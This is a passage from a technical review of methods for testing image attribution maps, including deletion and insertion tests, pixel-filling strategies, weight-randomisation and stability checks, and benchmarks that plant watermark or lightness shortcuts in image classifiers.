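The insertion test needs no new pictures here. For the good map, it restores the face first, then the hair, which produces the same partly covered portraits as the bad map's deletion test in the opposite order, so the area is also 0.68. The two areas are equal for any model, provided that both tests use the same fill, and *READ* relies on this to avoid reporting the same result twice. Its summary measure is the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 0.36 for the good map, −0.36 for the bad one and 0 for a random ranking.

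An area means little unless it is compared with the area for a random ranking. If the blank picture had scored 0.8 instead of 0.1, even an excellent map would have had a deletion area above 0.8. The comparison can also identify methods that perform poorly. In tests on tabular data, *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) found that two established methods, SHAP and MAPLE, had lower average insertion scores than a random ranking.

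### The holes themselves can lower the score

As with any masking, the score may drop because the model was not trained on pictures with grey holes, rather than because the mask removed something the model used.

*ICE* (2026), which concerns language models, argues that comparison with a random ranking solves this too. If both rankings go through the same kind of removal, the damage from the removal cancels out and any remaining difference is due to the ranking. That works only if the two sets of holes do equal damage, which may not be true in pictures. Removal guided by a coarse Grad-CAM map leaves one large hole, while a random ranking of pixels scatters small holes across the picture, each with new edges.

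Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, measured how much the fill matters. They tested three convolutional networks on three datasets: pets, ImageNet's everyday objects, and brain scans. They covered up to half of each picture, either from the top of the ranking or from the bottom, and recorded accuracy over the whole test set. With $A_0$ for the accuracy on intact pictures and $A_{\text{all}}$ for the accuracy on fully covered ones, two of their measures are

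$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{A_0-A^{\text{top}}_k}{A_0-A_{\text{all}}}, \qquad \text{retention}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{A^{\text{bottom}}_k-A_{\text{all}}}{A_0-A_{\text{all}}}$$

A good map scores high on both. The table gives the averages for Grad-CAM, integrated gradients (which adds up the gradients of the score along a path from a blank picture to the real one) and a random ranking. The last two fills are explained later.

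| | Zeros: loss | Zeros: retention | Interpolation: loss | Interpolation: retention | Adversarial: loss | Adversarial: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Random ranking | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

When the covered parts were filled with zeros, covering random parts of the picture did as much damage as covering the parts that Grad-CAM ranked highest. The retention column and the loss column for both other fills contradict the conclusion that Grad-CAM was worthless and integrated gradients was the better method, which someone would draw from this deletion test alone.

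The contradiction extends beyond two methods. On ImageNet, Hsieh and colleagues ranked all the methods twice, first by covering the highest-ranked parts of the picture first, then by covering the lowest-ranked parts first. When the covered parts were set to zero, the correlation between the two rankings was between −0.31 and −0.62, so methods that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. *EvalAttAI* (2023) had already described results in which a method did well on deletion but badly on insertion.

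### Retraining on the covered pictures

In a 2019 paper, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed an early remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They covered the top-ranked pixels in every training and test picture, trained a new model on the altered pictures, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Because the new model was trained on pictures with covered pixels, the covered test pictures were no longer unlike its training data. By this test, many popular heatmap methods were no better than a random ranking of pixels.

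This test takes a lot of computing because each heatmap method needs a new training run for each share of pixels covered. Testing ten methods at five levels takes 50 runs, before any repeats. The tester also needs the training data, so the test can't be used on most commercial detectors.

*EvalAttAI* points out a deeper problem, which is that the test evaluates the map on a newly trained model. Suppose a detector relies on mismatched earrings and a map correctly highlights the ears. With the ears covered, the new model can learn to use the hair instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, so the correct map would fail the test. ROAR therefore measures a property of the data, namely which pixels carry information about the label that the other pixels lack, and the original detector may have used something else.

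Retraining also lets a model use the shape of the covered area to predict the label, as Yao Rong and colleagues pointed out in 2022. If a map traces the outline of a dog, covering the highlighted pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole. A retrained model can learn to recognise the hole, so its accuracy stays high even though every pixel of the dog is gone.

### Filling the holes with something less conspicuous

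Rong and colleagues' own method, ROAD, skips the retraining and makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each covered pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise:

$$\hat{x}_i=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j\in\text{beside}}x_j+\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j\in\text{diagonal}}x_j+\varepsilon$$

Each of the four pixels directly beside a missing pixel counts twice as much as each of the four diagonal ones, and the weights add up to 1. When the neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the pixels in the hole together. This takes little compute, and in the experiments by Hsieh and colleagues it made the two orders of removal agree much better on ImageNet, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82.

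Averaging the neighbours can also leave some of the evidence in place. For instance, a smoothly shaded area comes back almost unchanged. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that this leftover evidence can make the rankings look consistent without making them correct. On the brain scans, consistency was poor, with a correlation of −0.02 for one network.

Filling the removed parts by interpolation creates a further difficulty when the model being tested is a detector of generated pictures. Programs also use interpolation to resize pictures, so the fill contains the sort of regularity between neighbouring pixels that a detector may have learned to recognise.

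A diffusion model can instead fill the covered regions with plausible new content. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, use one so that the completed picture resembles the training data and makes sense as a scene. They report that this significantly changes the evaluation results for attribution methods and makes those results more reliable. The tester needs a generative model suited to the type of picture and has to run it on every partly covered version, which takes far more computation than averaging neighbouring pixels.

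Realistic filling can mislead the test even for ordinary classifiers. A good generative model may paint a new dog's head onto a dog's body, and the score for "dog" will then stay high however much the classifier relied on the original head. A detector of generated pictures is meant to find exactly this kind of fill. In an experiment by Nebioglu and colleagues, a detector flagged 91% of unedited photographs after they had passed through an autoencoder, which suggests that the effect could be large. In a deletion test on a real photograph, the "AI-generated" score could rise with every step, whatever the map highlighted.

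### Replacing pixels with adversarial ones

Hsieh and colleagues avoid visible holes altogether. They first make an adversarial counterpart of the picture, a copy with small changes to its pixels that are calculated to make the model fail. To do this, they move every pixel ten times in the direction that increases the model's error, within a fixed limit. They set the limit so that accuracy on the complete counterparts is close to chance. The test then copies pixels from the counterpart $x^{\text{adv}}$ into the original picture, with $M = 1$ wherever the map says to replace a pixel:

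$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

The picture looks nearly the same throughout, and accuracy falls as the copied area grows.

This made the two orders of removal agree best in 30 of 48 combinations of data, model and type of feature, most of them audio or brain-wave recordings. For pictures, it gave the best agreement in five of nine combinations, and interpolation did in the other four. On ImageNet, interpolation gave the best agreement with all three networks, while the adversarial fill reached correlations of only 0.49 to 0.61. The adversarial test also ranked SmoothGrad-CAM++, a relative of Grad-CAM, above Grad-CAM itself, but their scores of 0.538 and 0.533 are tied given standard deviations of about 0.1.

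Hsieh and colleagues' check with random rankings is also weaker support for the method than it looks. They argue that a fill is suspect if, for a random ranking, covering the top first gives a different result from covering the bottom first. On pictures, the gap was 0.000 for the adversarial fill, 0.022 for interpolation and −0.001 for zeros. Zeros pass this check, although they gave the most contradictory rankings. This is expected, because the top and bottom halves of a random ranking are both random halves of the picture, so the holes do equal damage in both orders.

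The tester has to make a counterpart for each picture and needs the model's gradients, which an online service that returns only a score doesn't provide. It is unclear whether the method removes the original problem. Adversarial noise is rare in ordinary training data, so the altered pictures may be just as unlike that data as pictures with holes are. A drop in accuracy would then show where the model is vulnerable to tiny, carefully chosen changes, which may not be the parts of the picture its answer was based on.

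### Taking the direction of the change into account

Directed prediction change deals with a different fault in the deletion test. A plain gradient map is meant to show whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the score. Covering the pixel can make it brighter or darker, depending on the fill, but under the usual test, the score should drop either way.

For example, suppose a dark pixel has a positive gradient. Covering it with grey makes it brighter, and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.74. The map predicted exactly this, yet the deletion test counts it as an error. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, correct the sign. With $a_i$ for the attribution, $\Delta x_i$ for the change in the pixel and $\Delta s$ for the change in the score, a version in which positive means correct is

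$$\text{DPC}=\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\Delta x_i)\cdot\Delta s$$

They tested the corrected measure on photographs of skin lesions and on credit records, using 4,744 explanations from seven methods under many settings. A linear model is the clearest check because its gradient describes exactly how the score responds to each input. The usual measure rated the gradient about as low as random attributions, while the corrected measure rated it well above the other methods.

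The existing measure for maps of this kind is infidelity. It adds random noise $e$ to the picture many times and compares the change that the map $a$ predicts with the change in the model's score:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_e\left[\bigl(e\cdot a-(f(x)-f(x-e))\bigr)^2\right]$$

Iselborn and colleagues needed 640 model runs per picture for a stable estimate of infidelity and 40 for their own measure. Average computing time fell from 4,925 seconds to 594.

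This saving does not answer the objection about holes, because the method still covers pixels with a fixed value. Iselborn and colleagues leave the effects of unfamiliar inputs outside the scope of their paper. They also find the method less accurate on pictures than on tables. On pictures, each step covers many pixels at once, and a single sign has to represent the change in all of them, even though some become brighter and others darker.

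### Which conclusions survive

None of these replies gives a neutral way to remove part of a picture. ROAR's 2019 finding that many maps are no better than random depends on the retrained models, so it should not count as a settled fact about those methods. A good deletion or insertion score is also weak evidence on its own that a map is accurate. In one setting where the true features were known, *AttributionLab* (2023) compared each test's ranking of eight methods with their actual accuracy and found a correlation of 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion.

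A conclusion is more credible if it holds when the fill changes. If it doesn't, the test has mostly measured the fill. Hsieh and colleagues found that the gap between the two orders of removal was 0.52 to 0.60 for Grad-CAM and its three relatives, and 0.31 to 0.46 for the four gradient methods, across all three fills. The coarser maps therefore did rank regions better on convolutional networks. A tester with one map and one detector can run a smaller version of this check by removing regions from both ends of the ranking, using at least two very different fills, and comparing each result with those from random rankings. The random rankings should make holes of similar shape to the real ones, for instance by shifting the real heatmap to a random position.

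### Two cheap checks

Another test changes the model instead of the picture. If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. The tester computes the map, replaces the model's weights with random numbers, computes the map again and compares the two. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018. According to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), they found that several widely used methods produced similar-looking maps even after the weights were randomised. Such maps may show little more than the structure of the picture, much as an edge detector would. The check requires one extra map per picture and is still used, for instance in *READ*.

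It can only rule maps out. A map made of pure noise passes perfectly, because it is different every time.

The other check changes the picture slightly without changing the prediction, and tests whether the map stays the same too. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) did this with about 70,000 pictures, four networks and four methods. They rotated each picture by 15 degrees, moved it sideways by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise, or saved it as a JPEG at quality 40. If the original and changed pictures got different predicted classes, they dropped the pair, since a different prediction ought to have a different explanation.

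The score averages three numbers: how similar the two maps look, how well their pixel rankings agree, and how much their top 100 values overlap. A score of 1 means the maps are identical. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.72, integrated gradients 0.46, GradientSHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) 0.43 and LIME 0.33.

These scores make the weaker methods look better than they are. The ranking component is a correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so two unrelated rankings score 0.5. Integrated gradients scored 0.60, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.2, while Grad-CAM scored 0.97, a correlation of about 0.93. Grad-CAM's score is high partly because its coarse grid smooths over small changes.

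JPEG compression appeared to disturb the maps least. Averaged over the three methods other than LIME, the score was 0.58 for compression, 0.56 for brightness and noise, and 0.50 for rotation and shifting. The score for rotation and shifting is weak evidence about faithfulness. A faithful map should move when the object moves, but the maps are compared pixel by pixel, so this movement counts as instability.

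Another reason to doubt the figure for compression is that the prediction survived compression in only 1.0% of pairs on average, and in at most 11.7% for any combination of network and dataset. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar had not fine-tuned the networks for two of the three datasets, which partly explains the low rates. The published figures also conflict. The average survival rate for ImageNet is given as 63.3%, but even the highest rates reported for the five changes average only 41%. The design is therefore more useful than the numbers, at least for compression.

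A tester can save a picture at several JPEG qualities and compare the detector's heatmaps for copies with nearly the same score. Checking only that the verdict is still "AI-generated" is too lenient, because the score could have dropped from 0.95 to 0.55. If the score changes a lot, the comparison isn't valid, because a faithful map might change too.

A stable map can still be wrong, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say. For example, a map that always highlights the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable. The weight check would catch this map, and the stability check would catch the map made of noise, so the two are worth running together.

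### Eleven methods on three models

Kowsar and colleagues compared 11 methods on three models: the convolutional network ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP's image encoder. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical pictures, and included only pictures the model classified correctly.

The study measures faithfulness with insertion, deletion and infidelity. It measures robustness by adding slight noise to the picture and recording the largest change in the heatmap. Its "localisation" test starts from a blurred picture, restores the top-ranked regions and tracks how much of the model's original confidence returns. This test is similar to insertion and does not measure overlap with an object that somebody has outlined.

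The table shows the best method on ImageNet for each measure, with its score from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. Guided IG and IG-IDGI are variants of integrated gradients designed to reduce noise. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and occlusion masks parts of the picture with a sliding square.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
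|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | Grad-CAM, 0.630 | Grad-CAM, 0.525 | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, 0.397 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Guided IG, 0.038 | Guided IG, 0.068 | IG-IDGI, 0.062 |
| Localisation (higher is better) | Grad-CAM, 0.724 | Grad-CAM, 0.708 | Grad-CAM, 0.595 |
| Change under noise (lower is better) | Occlusion, 0.000 | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, 0.152 | IG-IDGI, 0.153 |

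No method does best throughout. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score but the worst deletion score, 0.165. The benchmark includes a version of integrated gradients that follows random paths, intended as a lower bound on performance. Its deletion score was 0.082, about half of Grad-CAM's, where lower is better. This makes the deletion scores hard to take at face value. The likely cause is again that removing scattered pixels does more damage than removing one compact region.

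Robustness had little to do with the other measures. For example, SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 had the second-best insertion score, 0.564, but by far the largest change under noise, 0.773. Infidelity hardly separated the methods, since the averages ranged only from 0.075 to 0.090 and the standard deviations were around 0.18.

The ranking of the methods changed again on medical pictures. On retinal scans with ResNet-50, SmoothGrad beat Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.695 against 0.511) and deletion (0.128 against 0.374), and its change under noise was only 0.102. On breast ultrasound, six of the 11 methods had deletion areas above 0.9, so covering the scan in the order they gave barely lowered the model's confidence. Grad-CAM's area was 0.411. A model with two classes has to put even a blank picture in one of them, and if that is the original class, a high deletion area need not mean that the map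 is bad. Detectors of generated pictures usually have two classes as well, so a blank picture's score is worth checking before starting.

Kowsar and colleagues use their results to recommend a method for each model and type of picture. The overall ranks behind these recommendations should be treated with caution because they count one localisation result twice. The ranks include two localisation measures, one based on confidence and one on whether the restored picture is classified correctly, but the published values for the two are identical in every row. Kowsar and colleagues also attribute occlusion's perfect stability on ResNet-50 to its fixed sliding window, but this explanation is incomplete, because occlusion's stability was 0.467 on ViT-Base with the same window. The raw scores still support the main conclusion that a method's performance on one model is a poor predictor of its performance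 on another.

### A trace that every patch carries

All the removal tests assume that the evidence the model uses is in a particular part of the picture. Compression and resizing leave traces across the whole picture, so the patches that remain still contain them.

The earlier detector scores 0.9 as long as any region with the trace is visible, and 0.1 once everything is covered. With five regions, its deletion and insertion areas are both 0.82 for every possible map, so even a random ranking gets a high insertion area. If the score instead depends on how much of the picture carries the trace, each region adds 0.16 and every map has an area of exactly 0.50, so again no map can beat a random ranking.

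A map that beats the random ranking can be more misleading. If the trace is strongest in the face, a map that highlights the face passes the test. In the worked example, the good map's deletion area would be 0.32 whether the face's contribution of 0.4 came from the shape of the eyes or from the JPEG compression of the same pixels.

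## Testing the explanation method on models whose features are known

Removal tests check a map against a model whose workings are unknown, so nobody knows for certain what a correct map would look like. A researcher who controls the training data can get closer to a known answer. The researcher adds a feature to the training pictures so that it predicts the label, trains one model on them, and trains another of the same design on pictures where the feature doesn't predict the label. The researcher then has to confirm with performance tests that only the first model relies on the feature, because a model can ignore a predictive feature. The next step is to apply the explanation method to both models' outputs for the same pictures. If the explanations look alike, the method can't be trusted to reveal this shortcut in a model that somebody else trained.

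### The photographer's watermark

The best-known success of heatmaps involves a shortcut that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's score among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score.

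The network's map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. The photographs came from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the horse pictures in particular often had a copyright watermark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the pictures, which considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but left the network's virtually unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

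The deep network had a shortcut of its own, which people missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by having a program group the maps by similarity. The shortcut came from the shape of the pictures rather than anything in the scene. The network accepted only square pictures, so a preprocessing step padded the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

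*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* concludes that in an extreme case, such as the copyright tag, an explanation can expose the fault from a single test picture. The edits show that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, but LRP might have highlighted the tag even if the model hadn't relied on it, because the lettering is bright and has sharp edges. The deep network is a partial control, since its decision didn't depend on the tag and its map didn't highlight it. But the two models are so different in design that their maps could differ for other reasons.

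### One watermark and three sets of training data

Clark and colleagues kept the model's design fixed and varied only the training data. The watermark, a logo with some text, appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the confounded version, on half of each in the balanced version, and on none in a third version. Each version had 4,800 photographs of each animal at 128 by 128 pixels, and the watermark covered 1,983 pixels, about 12% of the picture. For each version, they trained a small convolutional network from five random starts on each of five random splits.

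The performance measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture.

| Training data | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
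| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The top row confirms that the confounded model used the watermark. The balanced model did about equally well everywhere.

To see whether the maps reflected this, Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test picture, with and without the watermark, and computed the relative importance of the watermarked area (RIW):

$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i}$$

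Here $a_i$ is the absolute value of the attribution at pixel $i$, averaged over the colour channels, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. A value of 2 means a watermark pixel receives twice as much importance as the average pixel.

They tested integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, two variants of LRP, and deconvolution, an early method that also works backwards from the output to the pixels. For comparison, they treated the output of a simple edge filter and the raw pixel values as heatmaps, although neither involves a model. The table gives the average RIW for dog pictures with the watermark.

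| | Confounded model | Balanced model | No-watermark model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Raw pixel values (no model) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

For the same dogs without the watermark, the five methods gave values between 0.97 and 1.24. Every method therefore highlighted the watermark in every model, and the highest values came from models trained only on pictures without it. Moving the watermark to a random place in each picture gave similar results.

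Clark and colleagues summarise this with R-squared, the share of the variation in RIW that a factor accounts for. The watermark's presence in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Its relation to the label in training, which differs between the confounded and balanced models, accounted for 2% or 3%. They conclude that the maps mostly respond to salience, meaning bright or sharply outlined structures in the test picture, rather than to what the model has learned. This result extends the concern behind the weight-randomisation check to properly trained models.

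### Whether the maps were wrong

The 3% figure slightly understates how well the methods performed, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the large difference between those groups inflates the total variation. For the watermarked pictures alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training accounts for about 12% of the variation for integrated gradients and about 20% for LRP-αβ, according to a rough calculation from the published means and standard errors. The methods are still poor for diagnosis. If the values follow a bell curve, someone who saw the LRP-αβ value for one watermarked dog could correctly guess which of the two models produced it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

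The high values for the no-watermark model are weak evidence against the maps. That model had learned nothing about watermarks, but its AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half of the test pictures had them. The watermarks therefore changed its output, and a faithful map should show this. AUROC fell further, to 0.847, when most of the watermarks were on dogs. This suggests that the unfamiliar mark pushed scores towards "cat", since a push towards "dog" would have raised AUROC on those pictures.

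The balanced model is a better test. Its AUROC was almost the same whether the watermarks were mostly on dogs (0.887) or equally common on both animals (0.886), so the watermark can't have pushed its scores much towards either class on average. Yet its watermarked dogs had RIW values of 1.62 to 1.65 for four of the five methods. The watermark could still have shifted individual scores in opposite directions that cancelled out over many pictures. The average size of these shifts would have shown how much the model's output depended on the watermark. Clark and colleagues had matching pictures with and without the watermark, but they don't report it.

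Ignoring the sign of the attributions may also have removed useful information. In the confounded model, the watermark should consistently count towards "dog", while in the balanced model its pixels might count towards either animal.

In their most informative experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 meant the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained models performed almost identically. The confounded model still relied on the watermark: its AUROC was 0.92 on confounded data but 0.78 on balanced data. However, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area *less* importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, while deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more.

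The arithmetic of integrated gradients suggests why. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$a_i=(x_i-b_i)\times(\text{average gradient between } b \text{ and } x)$$

where $b$ is the baseline picture, usually all zeros. A bright watermark has values near 1 in the ordinary encoding and near 0 in the reversed one, and a pixel close to the baseline gets almost no credit, however steep the gradient. Zero also means black in one encoding and white in the other. The two maps therefore compare the picture with different blank pictures, and each could be a correct answer to its own question. A reader who only wants to know whether the model uses the watermark would still draw opposite conclusions from them.

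The study tested one small network design, used each method's default settings, and left out Grad-CAM, LIME and masking. Its results don't show that those three methods fail, but they are a reason to test them in the same way.

### A feature that covers the whole picture

Clark and colleagues' other experiment changed the lightness of entire pictures, which makes it closer to compression and resizing. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and converted each from red, green and blue to hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded data, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline data, every picture had the same standard distribution of lightness.

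The shortcut was stronger than the watermark. The confounded model's AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded data to 0.64 on balanced data, while the balanced model stayed at 0.89. The measure of importance compares the lightness channel $L$ with the average of all three channels:

$$\text{RIL}=\frac{\sum_i |a_i^L|}{\sum_i \frac{1}{3}\left(|a_i^H|+|a_i^L|+|a_i^S|\right)}$$

A value of 1 means that lightness receives exactly a third of the importance, and the maximum is 3.

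Every method except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whichever data the model had learned from. A model that uses darkness as a sign of an animal should give lightness more importance in a darkened picture. Only deconvolution did this, and only in the confounded model, where it gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures. Training did have some effect on the other methods, since the gap between bright and dark pictures was widest in the confounded model, especially for LRP-αβ. Clark and colleagues show this study's results as histograms and don't calculate R-squared for it.

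This test was possible only because the network received lightness as a separate channel. A detector that receives red, green and blue values has no channel for compression, so its attribution map cannot show whether the detector relied on compression.

### Whether a map should credit a suppressor

The balanced watermark may act as a suppressor, which raises the question of what a correct map would be. Stefan Haufe's group, which includes Clark, would leave it off the map, because they require an important feature to be associated with the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) writes this for a feature $X_j$ and a label $Y$, with $\not\perp$ for "is statistically associated with":

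$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

The condition is one-way, so an associated feature may still be unimportant. Many popular methods violate it. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear models, gradient methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights, which can be large for a suppressor.

This requirement matters in practice when engineers repair models. Clark and colleagues point out that a model that subtracts a watermark has no shortcut to fix, and that "correcting" it could lower its accuracy. An engineer can't tell from a map that highlights the watermark whether the model subtracts it or uses it as a shortcut.

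The opposing view is that a map should show whatever the model uses. A long-running debate about Shapley values concerns the same choice. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output when features are revealed one at a time, in every possible order. Calculating it requires filling in the features that are still hidden. The *interventional* version fills them in without regard to the visible ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this version as true to the model, because only features that the model uses receive credit. The *conditional* version fills them in with values that are likely given the visible ones, which makes it true to the data.

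The example of the lamp and the wall shows the difference. The model subtracts the wall's brightness from the object's, and both include the lamp's light. Each brightness is measured from its average, and the signal and the lamp's light vary independently, with the same normal distribution. If the object measures 5 and the wall 3, the output is 2.

| | Object | Wall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 5 | −3 | 2 |
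| Conditional | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |

In the conditional version, someone who knows only that the object measures 5 would attribute half of this to the signal and expect an output of 2.5. Revealing the wall then lowers the expected output to 2, so the wall contributes −0.5. If the wall is revealed first, it contributes nothing. The wall's average contribution is −0.25, so even the conditional version gives it some credit and breaks Haufe and colleagues' rule. The conditional version can also credit a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. For example, it could credit the faces when a detector responds only to compression.

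Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application.

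Association with the label is also an imperfect criterion. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which explains suppression in causal terms, argues that looking at each feature's association with the label separately isn't enough. For example, suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two lamps is on, and each lamp is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither lamp alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Haufe and colleagues' rule would forbid a map from marking either lamp.

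Even a method that aims to be true to the model can mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods whose attributions add up to the change in the score from the baseline, and whose attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. The paper proves that a positive attribution doesn't generally mean that raising the feature raises the output, and that a zero attribution doesn't mean that the output is independent of the feature. For example, take a model with one feature and the score $4x(1-x)$. The score is 0 at both $x=1$ and the baseline $x=0$, so the attribution at $x=1$ has to be 0, yet lowering $x$ to 0.5 raises the score to 1.

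The dispute matters less for shortcuts than it seems, because the two questions can be tested separately. Editing the picture can show whether the model uses a feature, and a statistical test on the data can show whether that feature is associated with the label. A feature must pass both tests to count as a shortcut, and a suppressor passes only the first.

### Making the model need the planted feature

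Clark and colleagues' confounded model could use the animal as well as the watermark, so nobody knows exactly how much importance the watermark should have received. Earlier benchmarks had a similar problem. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared attributions between pairs of models and pairs of pictures, using data made so that some features should matter more to one model than to the other. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that a model trained to recognise backgrounds can rely on the background alone, even if the objects in front of it also predict the label. They also retrained a model on a 2020 benchmark in which dogs and birds had backgrounds that predicted the label. The model could classify the pictures accurately from the foreground alone, so the claim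 that a correct map must highlight only the background had no basis.

Their remedy is to spoil the original labels. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a feature that depends on the new label. Without the added feature, no model can expect an accuracy above

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r=0.5$ the original content is useless, so a model can only do well by using the added feature or by luck. The probability of guessing at least 95% of 200 test pictures correctly is about $10^{-44}$.

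Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. They added a watermark, blur, noise, a change of brightness or a shift in hue within a known region of the picture. About 70 of the networks reached 95% accuracy. For these, almost all of the attribution should have been inside the altered region, but none of the five methods consistently put it there. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, did best. It put 69% of its attribution in the region when the region covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would put 40%. The results depended heavily on the type of alteration, and no method reliably detected less visible alterations.

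Zhou and colleagues also found that maps often identified the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If only one class has the watermark, its absence is just as informative, so a correct map for an unmarked picture should highlight the empty corner. Clark and colleagues' results fit this finding, because the confounded model's RIW for unmarked dogs was between 1.00 and 1.15, hardly above average, even though a missing watermark was evidence for "cat".

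A model may use only part of a planted feature, even one it needs, and may also learn other features. *AttributionLab* avoids this uncertainty by setting a network's weights by hand, but the resulting network is much less like those people want to explain.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, trained the network normally and then measured what it used. They rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because the birds are computer models, a program can remove a beak and render the scene again without leaving a hole. The training data also included birds with missing parts, so removing a part did not produce an unfamiliar kind of picture. They measured each part's importance by how far the network's score dropped without it, then checked whether the explanation ranked the parts in the same order.

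Across 24 combinations of explanation method and network, every method was weak at this ranking. The methods tended to find the important areas but not their relative importance. The order of the methods from best to worst also changed from one network to another. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure simplifies by treating each part separately. It will therefore underrate the beak and the tail if either alone is enough to identify the species.

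### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researcher knows which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who has no particular shortcut in mind. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

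They confirmed the reliance by adding the planted signal to pictures that lacked it and that the model didn't assign to the target class, then counting how many switched to that class. A model counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. This is a better check than measuring a drop in overall accuracy because it changes only the feature in question.

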